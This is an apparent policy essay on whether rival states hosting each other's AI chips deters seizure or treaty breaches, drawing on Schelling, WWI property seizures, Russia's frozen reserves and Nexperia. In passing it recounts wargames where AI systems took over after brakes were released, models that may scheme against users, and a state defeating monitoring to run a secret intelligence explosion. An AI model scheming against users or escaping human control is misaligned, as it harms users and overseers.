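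Replacement chips would also need to be running at the exposed site before the old ones are shipped back. Schelling once imagined a similar overlap, in which the United States could reassure the Soviet Union by sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia. Each year's class would arrive before the previous one left, so the Soviet Union would always have hostages.

Agreements that depend on future cooperation have another weakness if everyone knows when they will end. Williamson cites the economist Lester Telser, who studied agreements in which the only penalty for cheating is that the other side stops dealing. In the final year, neither party has any later cooperation to lose, so each expects the other to cheat. A party that cheats the year before therefore has no later cooperation to lose either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first. In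 Telser's model, this last-round problem does not arise if the end date is unknown.

Both governments could see Plan A's target date of 2040 approaching, so the prospect of future cooperation would restrain them less over time. Holding each other's chips helps because a country could still lose its chips on the last day. At a 30% capture rate, B would expect to lose more chips than it gained by seizing A's, even if it expected no further cooperation. At a 60% rate, B would hold back only while it expected future cooperation to be worth more than 24 units, so its restraint would fail some time before the end.

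Both sides also need a safe way to withdraw their chips. If B withdrew its 40 units first, it could then seize A's 100 without risking its own. If A withdrew first, it could do the same to B. Schelling suggests a way around such problems. Two people who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other gives as much may both be tempted to cheat, but if they pay in small installments, neither ever risks more than one installment. A and B could likewise withdraw in stages, with A removing five units and B two in each round. The chips still at risk would stay in the same proportion after each round, and there would be very little left to seize in the last one.

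An agreement may also end without warning because one country is close to superintelligence. Raub mentions "golden opportunities", in which the gain from cheating is so large that the prospect of later punishment no longer matters. A country might accept almost any consequence for taking a few extra chips if they let it reach superintelligence first.

Even then, a seizure would speed B up only if B captured more than it lost. At a 30% capture rate, B would have 90 units after retaliation instead of 100, which would slow its project. But until A retaliated, B would have 130. If A spent a month debating its response and B needed only a month to finish its project, the retaliation would come too late. Near the end of an AI race, the speed of retaliation could matter as much as its likelihood.

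### Seizure in small steps

A host could seize the chips in stages. It could announce a safety inspection of one building, then require local guards, then bar the owner's engineers from a few rooms and use the chips there itself. Each step would be too small to justify ending the agreement. Political scientists call this salami tactics. *Credible Commitments*, a set of university course notes that shares its title with Williamson's article, illustrates it with small moves against West Berlin.

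Suppose country B takes five of country A's 100 units. If A can respond only by seizing all 40 of B's units, it will probably do nothing, because seizing them would put its remaining 95 at risk for the sake of five. B can then take another five, and A faces much the same choice. After 20 such steps B would have the whole site, even though A's threat might have been believable as a response to a sudden takeover.

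Schelling recommends dividing the threat as well. For every five units B took, A could take two, the same proportion as 40 to 100. With a 90% chance of a response and a 30% capture rate, B would gain 1.5 units at each step and expect to lose 1.8. Small punishments are also more credible, because A would lose less by carrying them out. B would learn from the first few what to expect from the rest.

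This works only if A can take two units without taking 40. In direct exchange, A could padlock a single room if the site had separate blocks with their own power and network connections. Third-country hosting is weaker against gradual seizure, because A could hardly send troops across a border over a few racks of servers. Plan A's continue codes would partly fix this weakness, because a government could stop sending codes to a small number of its rival's chips and resume once the dispute ended.

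The governments would also need to agree on what counts as a step. Schelling notes that if the limits of a threat are vague, both sides will look for reasons to say that nobody has crossed them, since neither wants the punishment. Attaching the threat to a visible act can help, even if the act itself is harmless. In his example, a man who wants to kick a dog is punished a little for each step he takes toward it. For a data center, the steps might be replacing the guards, turning inspectors away or cutting the owner's data link. The line would have to be somewhat arbitrary, such as 48 hours without access for the owner's engineers.

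The owner could go further and make part of the response automatic. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling argues that deterrence often depends on leaving the opponent with the last chance to avoid a collision. Suppose that the exposed chips shut down whenever the owner's engineers have had no access for 48 hours. The host must then decide whether to lock the engineers out and lose the use of the chips, while the owner has nothing left to decide. A broken cable or a snowstorm could also trigger the shutdown, but the mistake would do little harm as long as the shutdown is reversible.

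If the host seizes the chips anyway, the owner has to demand them back instead of deterring the seizure. The course notes say that such a demand needs a deadline. They criticize Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, for saying during the Cuban missile crisis that he was prepared to wait for a Soviet answer until hell froze over. An owner that set no deadline would give the host's engineers time to break the locks on the chips.

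## Have states that held each other's assets refrained from taking them?

States have sometimes refrained from seizing a rival's property because the rival held some of theirs, but this restraint has seldom lasted once a war or a serious dispute over something else began. The known cases are imperfect tests of cross-hosting because the property was abroad for ordinary business reasons, and nobody had set the amounts so that each side had as much to lose as the other.

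### Enemy property in the First World War

In 1914 Europeans owned shops, factories, land and bank accounts in countries that their own would soon be fighting. Governments at war had customarily left such private property alone. 1914-1918-online's *Property Rights and Economic Nationalism* (2014) describes how this custom collapsed in about two months. By the end of September, Britain, France, Russia and Germany had all restricted enemy trade and property. It is difficult to say which government acted first, because none wanted to admit having been the first to break international law. Austria-Hungary followed in October and called its measures retaliation.

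Governments first made enemy owners register their property, then put it under state control, then appointed supervisors to run the businesses, and in some countries finally sold or closed them. Britain banned trade with the enemy on August 5, 1914, but did not give its Board of Trade the power to wind up any enemy-owned business until January 1916. Germany began liquidating British property six months later.

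The German government at first held back from seizing enemy property, because German interests abroad were much larger than enemy interests in Germany and it didn't want to provoke retaliation against them. This is what the deterrence condition predicts, since the country with the most exposed property has the most to fear from a round of seizures. Germany also wanted to keep enemy businesses intact so that they could help cover the payments it expected to impose after winning. Its restraint weakened once it became clear that the war would be long.

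Italy and Germany went further and put their restraint in writing. On May 21, 1915, three days before Italy went to war with Austria-Hungary, they secretly agreed to respect each other's citizens and property. The agreement barred each government from sequestering or liquidating the other's assets, and it protected patents, contracts and pensions. It lasted about 15 months, and only while the two countries were not at war with each other. In June 1916 Italy joined its allies in an economic pact against the enemy, and in August it began seizing German businesses and declared war on Germany. By February 1917 it had put 1,250 German firms under Italian control.

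France's justice minister, Aristide Briand, told parliament in April 1915 that enemy property was an "economic hostage" until the end of the war. But French judges had started taking over German firms before any special law existed, and sometimes liquidated them. In several countries, business groups and nationalists also saw a chance to remove foreign competitors. The holders wanted to keep the hostages, a risk Williamson's king avoids by offering the less attractive daughter.

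Retaliation didn't always match the original act in kind or place. German officials treated British property in Germany especially harshly, and 1914-1918-online suggests they were retaliating for Britain's attack on German assets in the colonies, which were worth far more than German property in Britain.

The Treaty of Versailles then ended any balance by letting the victors keep and liquidate German property on their territory when Germany could no longer take anything in return. It also made Germany responsible for compensating the owners. By the German authorities' own low estimate, Britain, France, Italy and Belgium liquidated property worth 8 billion gold marks.

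In *The Trading with the Enemy Acts in the age of expropriation, 1914–49*, Mulder (2020) traces how India, Pakistan and Israel adapted Britain's wartime act in the late 1940s to take property from people who had fled. Mulder argues that mass expropriation by states was much more common in the mid-20th century than historians usually suppose.

### Russia's frozen reserves

Central banks keep part of their reserves abroad as cash and bonds, which gives foreign governments control over them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze an estimated €260 billion to €300 billion of Russian assets. Meduza's *Euroclear rejects Moscow ruling seeking massive damages keeps Russian assets frozen* (2026) reports that Euroclear, a Belgian company that keeps securities for banks and governments, holds about €190 billion of these assets.

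Russia's large reserves abroad didn't deter it from invading Ukraine, apparently because it didn't expect to lose them. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said a month later that nobody had predicted the freeze. Russia had been moving its reserves out of dollars since 2018, much of them into euros, so it seems to have prepared for American sanctions and misjudged how the Europeans would respond.

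Russia retaliated against the Western property within its reach. It made companies put payments to many foreign investors into ruble accounts, from which the investors could not freely move money abroad. In 2023 it put the Russian businesses of several Western companies, including Fortum, Danone and Carlsberg, under temporary state management. Since 2024 the European Union has used income from frozen Russian assets to help Ukraine but has left the assets themselves in Russia's name.

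In December 2025 the EU came close to going further by lending Ukraine money backed by the frozen assets. While governments argued about the plan, the Russian central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow for €200.1 billion, of which €181.5 billion was for actual damages and the rest for lost profits (Interfax, 2026). Belgium's government feared Russian retaliation and huge legal bills, so it demanded guarantees from the other members. EU leaders then decided that the EU would borrow €90 billion itself instead of using the assets.

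This is the closest the dispute came to a deterred seizure, though the threat of Russian retaliation was only part of the reason. Some governments and bankers also worried that other central banks would take their reserves out of Europe. Schelling's point about future cooperation may explain more than the foreign assets Russia held as hostages.

The freeze and the lawsuits continued through 2026. On May 15 the Moscow court awarded the central bank the full sum, about 18.2 trillion rubles. Euroclear lost an appeal in July, and a third court rejected another on October 22, according to RIA Novosti's *Суд в Москве отклонил кассационную жалобу Euroclear на взыскание по иску ЦБ* (2026). Reuters' *Moscow court rejects Euroclear appeal in frozen assets case, state media reports* calls the July decision partly symbolic, because Russian courts have no authority in the EU, but adds that the central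 bank could seek Euroclear's assets in China, the United Arab Emirates or Kazakhstan. The central bank is also challenging the freeze in the EU's General Court.

Euroclear has sued the central bank in turn. In Euronext's *Euroclear sues Russian central bank over €220 billion damages claim*, a spokesperson argues that only the Belgian courts' jurisdiction matters to the company. The Moscow court had allowed immediate enforcement by then, but the central bank had not yet acted on it. After more than four years, each side still holds the assets it took, and neither will obey the other's courts.

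### Leased aircraft

Russian airlines leased hundreds of planes from foreign companies, many of them based in Ireland. In late February 2022 the EU banned the supply of aircraft to Russia and gave leasing companies until March 28 to end their contracts. More than 400 of these planes, worth about $10 billion, were then in Russia. On March 10 the Russian government restricted the export of aircraft, and four days later a new law let airlines register foreign-owned planes in Russia and keep flying them.

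AerCap, the largest aircraft leasing company, recovered 22 aircraft, mostly because they were outside Russia at the time, and lost 113. Western manufacturers stopped supplying parts and maintenance, but Russian airlines kept most of the fleet flying with parts taken from other planes or bought from dealers in third countries.

The courts mainly decided who should pay for the lost planes. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled that a Russian government order had caused the owners to lose their planes on March 10, 2022, and that their war-risk insurers were liable. The case covered 147 aircraft and 16 engines, and AerCap alone won just over $1 billion. Russia had also paid for some planes, presumably because its airlines wanted undisputed ownership. In 2023 AerCap accepted $645 million from a Russian insurer for 17 aircraft and some engines leased to Aeroflot.

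The timing matters most for cross-hosting. The EU had in effect ordered the owners to bring their planes home, and it announced the deadline a month ahead. Russia would lose the planes if it waited, so it kept them. Any government that told its companies to leave a data center at risk of seizure by a certain date would give the host the same reason to seize it before then.

The EU imposed the sanctions, but leasing companies lost the planes and insurers paid for much of the loss. Chips in an exposed data center might likewise belong to Microsoft or Alibaba, so the threat of losing them would restrain Washington or Beijing only as far as that government cared about the company's loss. A government that promised in advance to compensate its companies would bear more of the loss itself, so the threat of seizure would restrain it more.

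### Nexperia

The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, involves far simpler chips than those in AI data centers. Nexperia's chips go into cars and consumer electronics. Before the dispute, its European factories made silicon wafers, and a plant in Dongguan, China, turned many of them into finished chips. About 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The Netherlands therefore had authority over the headquarters, while China had authority over a factory the headquarters could not do without.

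On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economic affairs minister acted first by invoking the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law that no government had used since 1952. He feared that Nexperia's chief executive was improperly moving money and technology to a foreign entity (Government of the Netherlands, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025*, 2025). The order barred Nexperia from moving parts of its business or dismissing executives without approval (Saha, *Dutch government lifts emergency controls on Nexperia*, 2025). Nexperia kept its factories and could continue production.

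China answered on October 4 by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Carmakers soon began running out of parts, and Honda had to close a factory in Mexico, according to AP's *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* (2025). Later that month, Nexperia's headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. After a trade deal between China and the United States, Beijing agreed to let the exports resume, and on November 19 the Dutch minister suspended his order after 50 days. The Dutch government called the suspension a constructive response to Chinese goodwill, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that China's reply had become too expensive for Dutch and European industry.

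Wingtech did not regain control when the two governments settled their part of the dispute, however, because a court in Amsterdam had suspended Nexperia's chief executive in October 2025 and put nearly all the shares under an administrator. Nexperia board members had asked the court to step in. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that Wingtech's subsidiary still owns the shares but has temporarily lost its majority of the votes, and that the minister's order played no role in the court's decision.

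In February 2026 the Dutch court kept its measures in place and noted that Nexperia's Chinese divisions had split from the rest of the company. In August Wingtech announced that a Chinese court had frozen shares in five of Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries. Evertiq's *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million* (2026) connects the freeze to a lawsuit in which Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan. Nexperia (2026) responded that the measures did not affect its daily operations.

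In November Nexperia demanded $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, alleging that they had built a competing supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). The Dutch court then ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the order has no effect in China and that anyone who helps violate the Chinese court's orders may be liable there, according to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times (2026, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*). A manager with duties in both countries could therefore break one country's law by obeying the other's. Wingtech's shares lost more than 70% of their value between the start of 2026 and mid-November.

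China's response got the Dutch government to back down, which suggests that a rival will sometimes retreat if it quickly loses something it needs. But neither side regained what it had before. The threat of such a response had also failed to prevent the Dutch order, perhaps because the minister saw the order as a narrow measure against one executive and didn't expect a national response.

Nexperia's divided production also resembled Schelling's torn treasure map, since the wafers were in Europe and the finishing plant was in China. The Chinese division began looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025 and had resumed operations at Dongguan by September 2026. Each side's leverage over the other weakened within a year because many companies can make such wafers. Codes that lock AI chips would provide more lasting leverage only if nobody could find a substitute for the codes.

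### Attackers outside the bargain

Both parties to a cross-hosting agreement could keep it and still lose their chips to a third party. On March 1, 2026, Iran damaged three Amazon data centers. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) quotes Amazon's statement that drones had "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates, while a nearby strike damaged one in Bahrain. Banks, payment services and delivery apps in the region had outages.

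Iran's aim is less certain. Iran's Fars News Agency said that the Bahrain site was targeted deliberately, to learn what role such centers played in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amazon declined to comment on this claim and that it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected American military computing. The attack is believed to be the first in which a country deliberately bombed data centers from the air.

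Neither Bahrain nor the Emirates was in a dispute with Amazon. Iran was already at war with the United States and had no comparable data centers on American soil, so Washington could not deter it by threatening to seize any. Brookings concludes that no agreement with a host state can guarantee the physical safety of compute. Plan A would have the same weakness, because a country with few AI chips of its own would lose nothing under the agreement if it bombed the American site in Mongolia or the Chinese one in Canada. Only ordinary military deterrence would discourage such an attack.

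An outside attack could also upset the balance between the partners. In the invented example where country A has 100 units in B and B has 40 in A, suppose a third country destroyed B's 40. B could then seize A's 100 without putting any chips at risk, although neither partner had broken the agreement. The partners would have to agree beforehand on how soon B must replace its lost chips and whether A could switch off some of its own in the meantime.

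Attackers can disrupt a data center without hitting it by cutting the cables its owner uses to reach it. Kahn counts 17 submarine cables through the Red Sea, which carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. Mongolia is even more exposed. It borders only Russia and China, so any cable from an American data center there would have to cross one of them.

### Does interdependence restrain states?

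Political scientists have long disagreed about whether countries that are economically dependent on each other are less likely to fight. Bruce Russett and John Oneal, in *Triangulating Peace* (2001), found that pairs of countries with more trade had fewer military disputes. Katherine Barbieri, in *The Liberal Illusion* (2002), found that close economic ties could make disputes more likely. The results depend partly on how researchers measure dependence and which pairs of countries they include. Both books also measure only military disputes, but a government can seize a foreign-owned factory without sending soldiers abroad.

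Dale Copeland offered a way to reconcile such findings in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argues that dependence on trade restrains a government that expects trade to continue, but pushes one that expects to lose it toward war. Suppose a country gains 10 units a year from trade and would lose 6 if its partner cut it off, because its industry has come to rely on imports. If its leaders see a 90% chance that trade will continue, they expect to gain 8.4 units. If they see only a 20% chance, they expect to lose 2.8 even though the current level of trade is the same, and may prefer to take by force what they now buy.

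One of his cases is Japan, which bought most of its oil from the United States. In July 1941 Washington froze Japanese assets, which in practice ended the oil sales, and in December Japan attacked. If the theory is right, exposed data centers would restrain the United States and China only while each expected to keep using its own. A change of government could replace that caution with fear, even if the number of chips at risk stayed the same.

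Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman pointed out in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that finance and communications run through a few hubs, rather than the web of mutual dependence that writers on globalization had often pictured. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and shut others out, which they call the panopticon and chokepoint effects. Euroclear is such a hub for bonds. The EU could freeze Russia's reserves there in a few days, whereas Russia had no hub of its own holding European assets of similar size.

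A country that hosts a data center has both advantages. Cross-hosting is unusual because it would deliberately give each rival a chokepoint over the other. The cases suggest that this balance rarely arises by accident, and a government with an advantage in chips would have to give up some of that advantage to create it.

### Seizures that never happened

Records of seized property overrepresent the failures of deterrence, because its successes leave hardly any trace. If 100 governments were each tempted to seize the assets of a country that held some of theirs, and fear of retaliation stopped 90 of them, a historian would find ten seizures but perhaps no record of why the other 90 governments held back. The historian might then conclude that mutual holdings never work.

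James Fearon discussed a version of this difficulty in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002). Researchers often test deterrence on crises, but a crisis usually begins when a challenger already knows about its opponent's interests and strength and challenges it anyway. The most easily deterred challengers never enter the sample. Those who remain are unusually determined or doubt the threat, so threats seem less effective than they are.

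Cases of restraint can also make the deterrent effect look stronger than it is. American and German companies own vast amounts of property in each other's countries, and neither government seizes it. But neither has much reason to, and both have courts that protect foreign owners, so their restraint is weak evidence that exposed assets deter seizure. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to compare pairs of countries with similar motives to seize, some with assets at risk in the other country and some without. Governments also choose where to keep their assets, and one that plans to start a fight may bring its property home beforehand. The countries that leave assets exposed may therefore be those that already intended to keep the peace, which would make the exposure look like a deterrent even if it had no effect.

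Cases where governments hesitated or backed down are better evidence of deterrence than a count of seizures. Germany's caution in 1914, its pact with Italy, the EU's decision not to take the principal of Russia's frozen assets and the Dutch retreat over Nexperia all show that governments considered possible or actual retaliation. This evidence is also uncertain, because officials nearly always had several reasons and may have preferred to give the one that sounded most respectable.

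### What carries over to chips

The assets in these cases differ from AI chips in how long they last and in what their owners can do to them remotely.

| Asset | How long it stays valuable | What the owner can do from abroad | What the holder can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank reserves | Indefinitely, and they can earn income | Very little except sue | Keep the income, or confiscate the whole |
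| Leased aircraft | Decades, with maintenance | Cut off parts and technical support | Fly them at home and to some friendly countries |
| Nexperia's Chinese plant | Many years | Stop sending wafers | Run it, after finding other wafers |
| AI chips | A few years | Wipe them, or lock them if the hardware allows | Run its own models, unless a lock stops it |

A long freeze is much harsher for chips than for money because chips age quickly. If Russia and the EU settled tomorrow, Russia's central bank could get its reserves back with interest, but even the best Russian AI chips held in Belgium since February 2022 would now be several generations old. A host could therefore punish an owner severely by locking the building for two years, without confiscating anything. But a host that wanted to use the chips itself would have to move faster than Britain, which took almost 18 months to go from controlling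 German businesses to having a general power to liquidate them.

Lawsuits are too slow to recover seized chips. The dispute over Nexperia has been in Dutch and Chinese courts for more than a year, and the London aircraft judgment came more than three years after the loss. A cross-hosting agreement would need a way to return or restart seized chips within weeks.

An owner's ability to wipe or lock chips remotely is the most hopeful difference from these earlier cases. Aircraft owners had to leave working planes in Russia, and German owners could not disable their factories in Britain from abroad. In 1914, businessmen's eagerness to take over their foreign competitors worked against restraint. A lock that could not be bypassed would remove that temptation, but none of these cases tested one.

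Russia took leased planes after it invaded Ukraine, and the European powers took each other's shops after they went to war in 1914. These conflicts began over other things, and by the time governments took the property, future cooperation was already worth little to them. Chips would be at least as vulnerable at such a time, and more useful. A seized shop did little to help an army in 1914, but a government at war could use a captured data center for intelligence or weapons design within days, if it could get the chips to run.

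## Would a state carry out the threat?

The governments in these cases usually retaliated when a rival took their property. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites four days after the Dutch order, and Russia took over Western businesses after the West froze its reserves. A threat to answer the seizure of chips by seizing some in return is therefore fairly credible. Plan A also relies on a much less credible threat. If one country broke the limits on AI development without interfering with anyone else's chips, the other would have to destroy that country's data centers, knowing that it would then lose its own.

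| | Answering a seizure | Punishing a breach of the AI limits |
|---|---|---|
| What the injured state has already lost | Its chips in the other country | Nothing yet |
| What it would lose by responding | Little more | Its own exposed chips |
| How sure it can be of the offense | Certain, since the offender holds the site | Experts may disagree |
| What the response achieves | The offender loses chips too | A dangerous project slows down, if the response comes in time |

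In the earlier invented example, country A keeps 100 units of compute in country B, and B keeps 40 in A. If B seizes the 100 units, A has no chips left in B to protect, so it can take B's 40 units and use whatever survives, or hold them to trade for its own. The main exceptions are a seizure in small steps, which leaves A with chips still at risk, and a site in a third country, where A's troops would first have to cross a border. A 90% chance of retaliation seems reasonable for a sudden takeover under direct exchange, but it may be much too high if American troops would have to enter Canada to reach a Chinese site.

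Suppose instead that A starts an intelligence explosion without seizing any compute. B can destroy A's 100 units in B, but A would then have no reason to spare B's 40 units in A. A would lose little by retaliating, so its threat to do so is believable, and this gives B a reason not to act. Hosting compute on each other's territory therefore discourages seizure, but it also protects a country that breaks the deal.

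### Davidson's argument

Tom Davidson's critique for Forethought compares Plan A with nuclear deterrence, which keeps the peace as long as both countries are too frightened to act. In Plan A, the same fear would stop China from destroying American data centers. But the plan works only if China is willing to destroy them when the United States starts racing, so that fear would produce "the opposite result from what Plan A needs".

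After an American breach, China could either destroy the American data centers and lose its own, or leave everything standing and race. The harm to Chinese citizens and companies from destroying them would be immediate and certain, while the danger from AI would still be a forecast. In Davidson's examples, views of that danger could range from a 99% chance that an intelligence explosion would cause human extinction to a 10% risk of extinction without an explosion. A leader who heard both views from advisers would have an excuse to wait. Companies would also fight to save their property. Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects far greater pressure against destroying whole industries.

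Punishment might also come too late. According to Forethought, a careful cheat would defeat the monitoring, start an intelligence explosion in secret, and keep copying the improved models and research to other places. It would also prepare to defend its data centers and to destroy its rival's as soon as the rival found out. If the United States cheated this way, China might destroy every exposed American data center and still face an opponent with much better AI than its own.

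### A faster explosion and a weaker China

Davidson's worry becomes more serious as the number of chips grows. The AI Futures Project expects compute under Plan A to grow about a hundredfold from 2030 to the start of 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. By the group's rule, each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, so a hundredfold increase would make it 25 times faster. The two hundredfold increases together would make it 625 times faster, which Forethought rounds to 600.

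| When the deal fails | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | How long a year-long explosion would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | A year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | About 600 | Less than a day |

The 2040 figure is very uncertain. Larsen's range for a tenfold change in compute, 3.5 to 8, would put it anywhere from about 150 to about 4,000. More chips also cannot speed up every step of research, since some experiments need a fixed time, such as a week, to show a result. But governments also take time to act. If the deal failed in 2033 and leaders debated their response for five days, a third of the explosion would already be over.

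Forethought also calculates how far China would fall behind the United States if both countries lost their new chips. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute, China has 20% and other countries have 45%. The chips that the threat doesn't cover are divided in the same proportions as all compute was before the deal, with 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for the rest. If each country destroyed the other's exposed chips, the ratio of Chinese to American compute would fall from about 1:2 to 1:10.

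China would therefore weaken its own position by punishing an American breach, while the United States would strengthen its relative position by punishing a Chinese one. This makes the American threat more believable, although the United States may be the country that most needs deterring. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because the country in the lead will be more inclined to think things are fine and keep going. The same confidence could later lead the United States to break a deal it had made.

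China might still act. If an intelligence explosion took less than a day and the United States had started first, China would probably lose the race whether the compute ratio was 1:2 or 1:10. Destroying the new chips would at least slow the United States and give China time to bargain. The copied models would have to run on pre-deal chips, which by 2040 would provide only about a ten-thousandth of the world's compute.

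Davidson thinks the arrangement is stable only while both governments remain convinced that a fast intelligence explosion could let AI escape human control. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that governments would also destroy American chips if they expected the United States to build superintelligence and conquer the world. He is probably right, and a government could fear conquest without believing that AI could escape control.

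### How much time destruction buys

Davidson reads Plan A as also confining chip factories and robots to zones where the rival could easily destroy them, since a country that kept its factories and robots could quickly rebuild. Carrying out the threat would then wreck most of the physical economy in both countries, and he doubts that either government would do it.

The plan's growth figures support his point about factories. Suppose compute has been growing by 58% a year, about the middle of the range that Forethought cites for 2034 to 2040. Chips made in the latest year would then be about 37% of the total. A country that lost its data centers but kept its factories could replace that many within a year, though it would also need new buildings and power. With 37% of the former compute, an intelligence explosion would take only about twice as long as before. Sparing the factories would make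 the threat easier to carry out, but destroying the data centers alone would delay the explosion very little.

*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* models how long military strikes would delay superintelligence. In the model, destroying even 90% of a country's compute causes very little delay, because new chips soon replace the old ones. Attacks on the chip supply chain can cause a delay almost ten times as long, but they lose much of their effect around the time powerful AI models appear, since by then the country has most of the chips it needs. No attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years. A government could also respond by giving nine-tenths of its surviving chips to its leading AI company, which nearly cancels out the delay from a combined strike on data centers and factories.

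That model covers strikes on a rival's homeland, where the attacker would have to hit several dozen targets. Plan A would make the targets much easier to reach, but a government would still gain the most from destroying the chips when it had the least proof that it needed to.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Luisa Rodriguez raised Davidson's objection when she interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours. Kokotajlo agreed that the costs would be "definitely huge, but that's good", because states would then settle ordinary disputes through diplomacy.

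In the plan's 2031 example, China discovers continual learning, and he accepts that a US threat to destroy China's compute over it might not be credible. The United States could instead use tariffs or export controls, or decline to invite China to the Olympics. He expects that the more an activity frightens other powers, the less likely it is to happen.

His reply implies a threshold. A government has reason to destroy its rival's chips if:

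chance of catastrophe × harm it would do × share of the danger that destruction removes > loss from retaliation

Suppose a government counts the catastrophe as 1,000 units of harm and thinks that destroying its rival's chips would halve the danger. If it would lose 50 units to retaliation in 2031, it should act once it puts the chance of catastrophe above 10%. By 2039 it might depend much more on AI and stand to lose 300 units, so it would wait until the chance passed 60%.

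If the rival had copied out its models and kept its factories, destruction might remove only a fifth of the danger. The threshold would then be 25% in 2031 and 150% in 2039, so no probability would be high enough in 2039. These numbers are invented, and a government that saw human extinction as an almost unlimited harm would act much sooner. But they show a problem with relying on destruction having a high economic cost. That cost rises as the economy comes to depend on AI, and the threshold rises with it, whether or not anyone wants it to.

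The growing loss would also make a breach riskier, so the threat could deter a country even if its rival did not seem certain to act. If a country expected to gain 100 units from breaking the deal and lose 300 if its rival responded, it would hold back whenever it thought the chance of a response was greater than one in three. The growing loss would be less of a deterrent if the prize were superintelligence, because the expected gain could be far greater than the value of any number of chips.

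Governments sometimes punish a breach even when their own side's property is exposed to seizure. The EU joined the freeze on Russia's reserves in 2022, when Irish and other foreign companies had about $10 billion of aircraft in Russia. But that amount was small relative to the EU's economy, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine was beyond doubt.

### An ambiguous breach

A breach of an AI agreement might be far harder to recognize. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan imagined an Indian company that publishes a paper about making its AI smoother to use. India's lenient regulator approves the work. Some academics then notice that the model also seems smarter, although standard tests don't show it, and suspect the company has left out important details.

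They write to the American AI regulator, which has 200 employees and is already handling complaints about bias in a European model, the persuasiveness of a Brazilian one, and an ocean data center that harms fish. By the time it makes progress with the Indians, companies in Europe and the United States have probably copied the technique. No disaster has happened, so nobody starts a diplomatic fight. A month later, researchers find signs that models using the technique may be more inclined to scheme against their users. A month after that, the regulator asks the American president to threaten other leaders with war, if necessary, over a change in a test score.

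The story is partly a joke about bureaucracy, but each decision in it is reasonable. Nobody would destroy a country's data centers over an incomplete paper. By the time the evidence is stronger, the president would be punishing India for something American companies also do. The commenter doubts that governments could slow AI research by more than a factor of two this way, and expects those most willing to bend the rules to gain an advantage.

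Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his greatest worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. He hopes public research will help, because a company's rivals will have a reason to show regulators what is wrong with its work. But a rival that sees a useful new technique can also copy it, as the European and American companies do in the Indian example. If rivals gain more by copying a technique than by reporting it, publishing the research could spread a breach before anyone has decided that the technique is one.

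### A new president

Kokotajlo himself described a scenario in which states would find it harder to carry out the threat. After several good years, the United States elects a president who is very keen on AI. Researchers have made real progress on safety, and some American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. They let their AI systems start improving themselves. China, Russia and the Europeans doubt the companies' arguments, but they think things will probably be fine and don't want to wreck their economies over an unlikely disaster. The United States "calls their bluff", as Kokotajlo put it to 80,000 Hours, and everyone else hopes for the best.

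Something similar has happened in games the AI Futures Project runs to test its ideas. In about ten of them, the United States and China were already interested in a deal like Plan A at the start. Kokotajlo recalls one in which the countries restricted compute without making research public. They made little progress on safety over several years, and then a new American administration "let off the brakes". The AI systems that followed took over. He thinks something like this happened roughly twice. This shows that players who know the plan well can find such behavior natural, but a few games among them can't establish how often real governments would behave this way.

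He argues that even this outcome would be better than what he expects without a deal, because the world would have had extra years to prepare and examine the evidence, and because governments that chose not to destroy the chips must have thought the danger fairly small. But their restraint would show only that they feared the breach less than the economic loss from destroying the chips. They might be wrong about the danger, and by 2040 the loss could be so large that they would tolerate a risk they would have rejected in 2031.

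Davidson compares the outcome with a race that began before the extra chips existed. If the threat of destruction failed to restrain it, an explosion under Plan A would be 25 to 600 times faster than in that earlier race. The two men therefore disagree partly about how much the years of delay would help. A fast explosion might matter little if researchers had used those years to make AI safe, but if they had made only modest progress, as in the game, the new administration would face the same problem with much less time to solve it.

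In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that each country could gain power by secretly exceeding any agreed limit on AI, even if fear had led both to set the limit low. Another replied that countries sometimes honor their commitments even when they would gain by breaking them. They do, but a promise not to build something is easier to keep than a promise to wreck part of one's own economy, especially if a previous president made it.

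### Deciding what counts as a breach

Plan A leaves governments to bargain over which research is too dangerous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes the plan's expectation that countries will ban practices "generally agreed to be unsafe by a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)", and compares this to having "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It argues that a better procedure would probably be hard to add, because any rule that suited the United States would tend not to suit China. Neither power would want other countries' votes to settle a dispute between the two.

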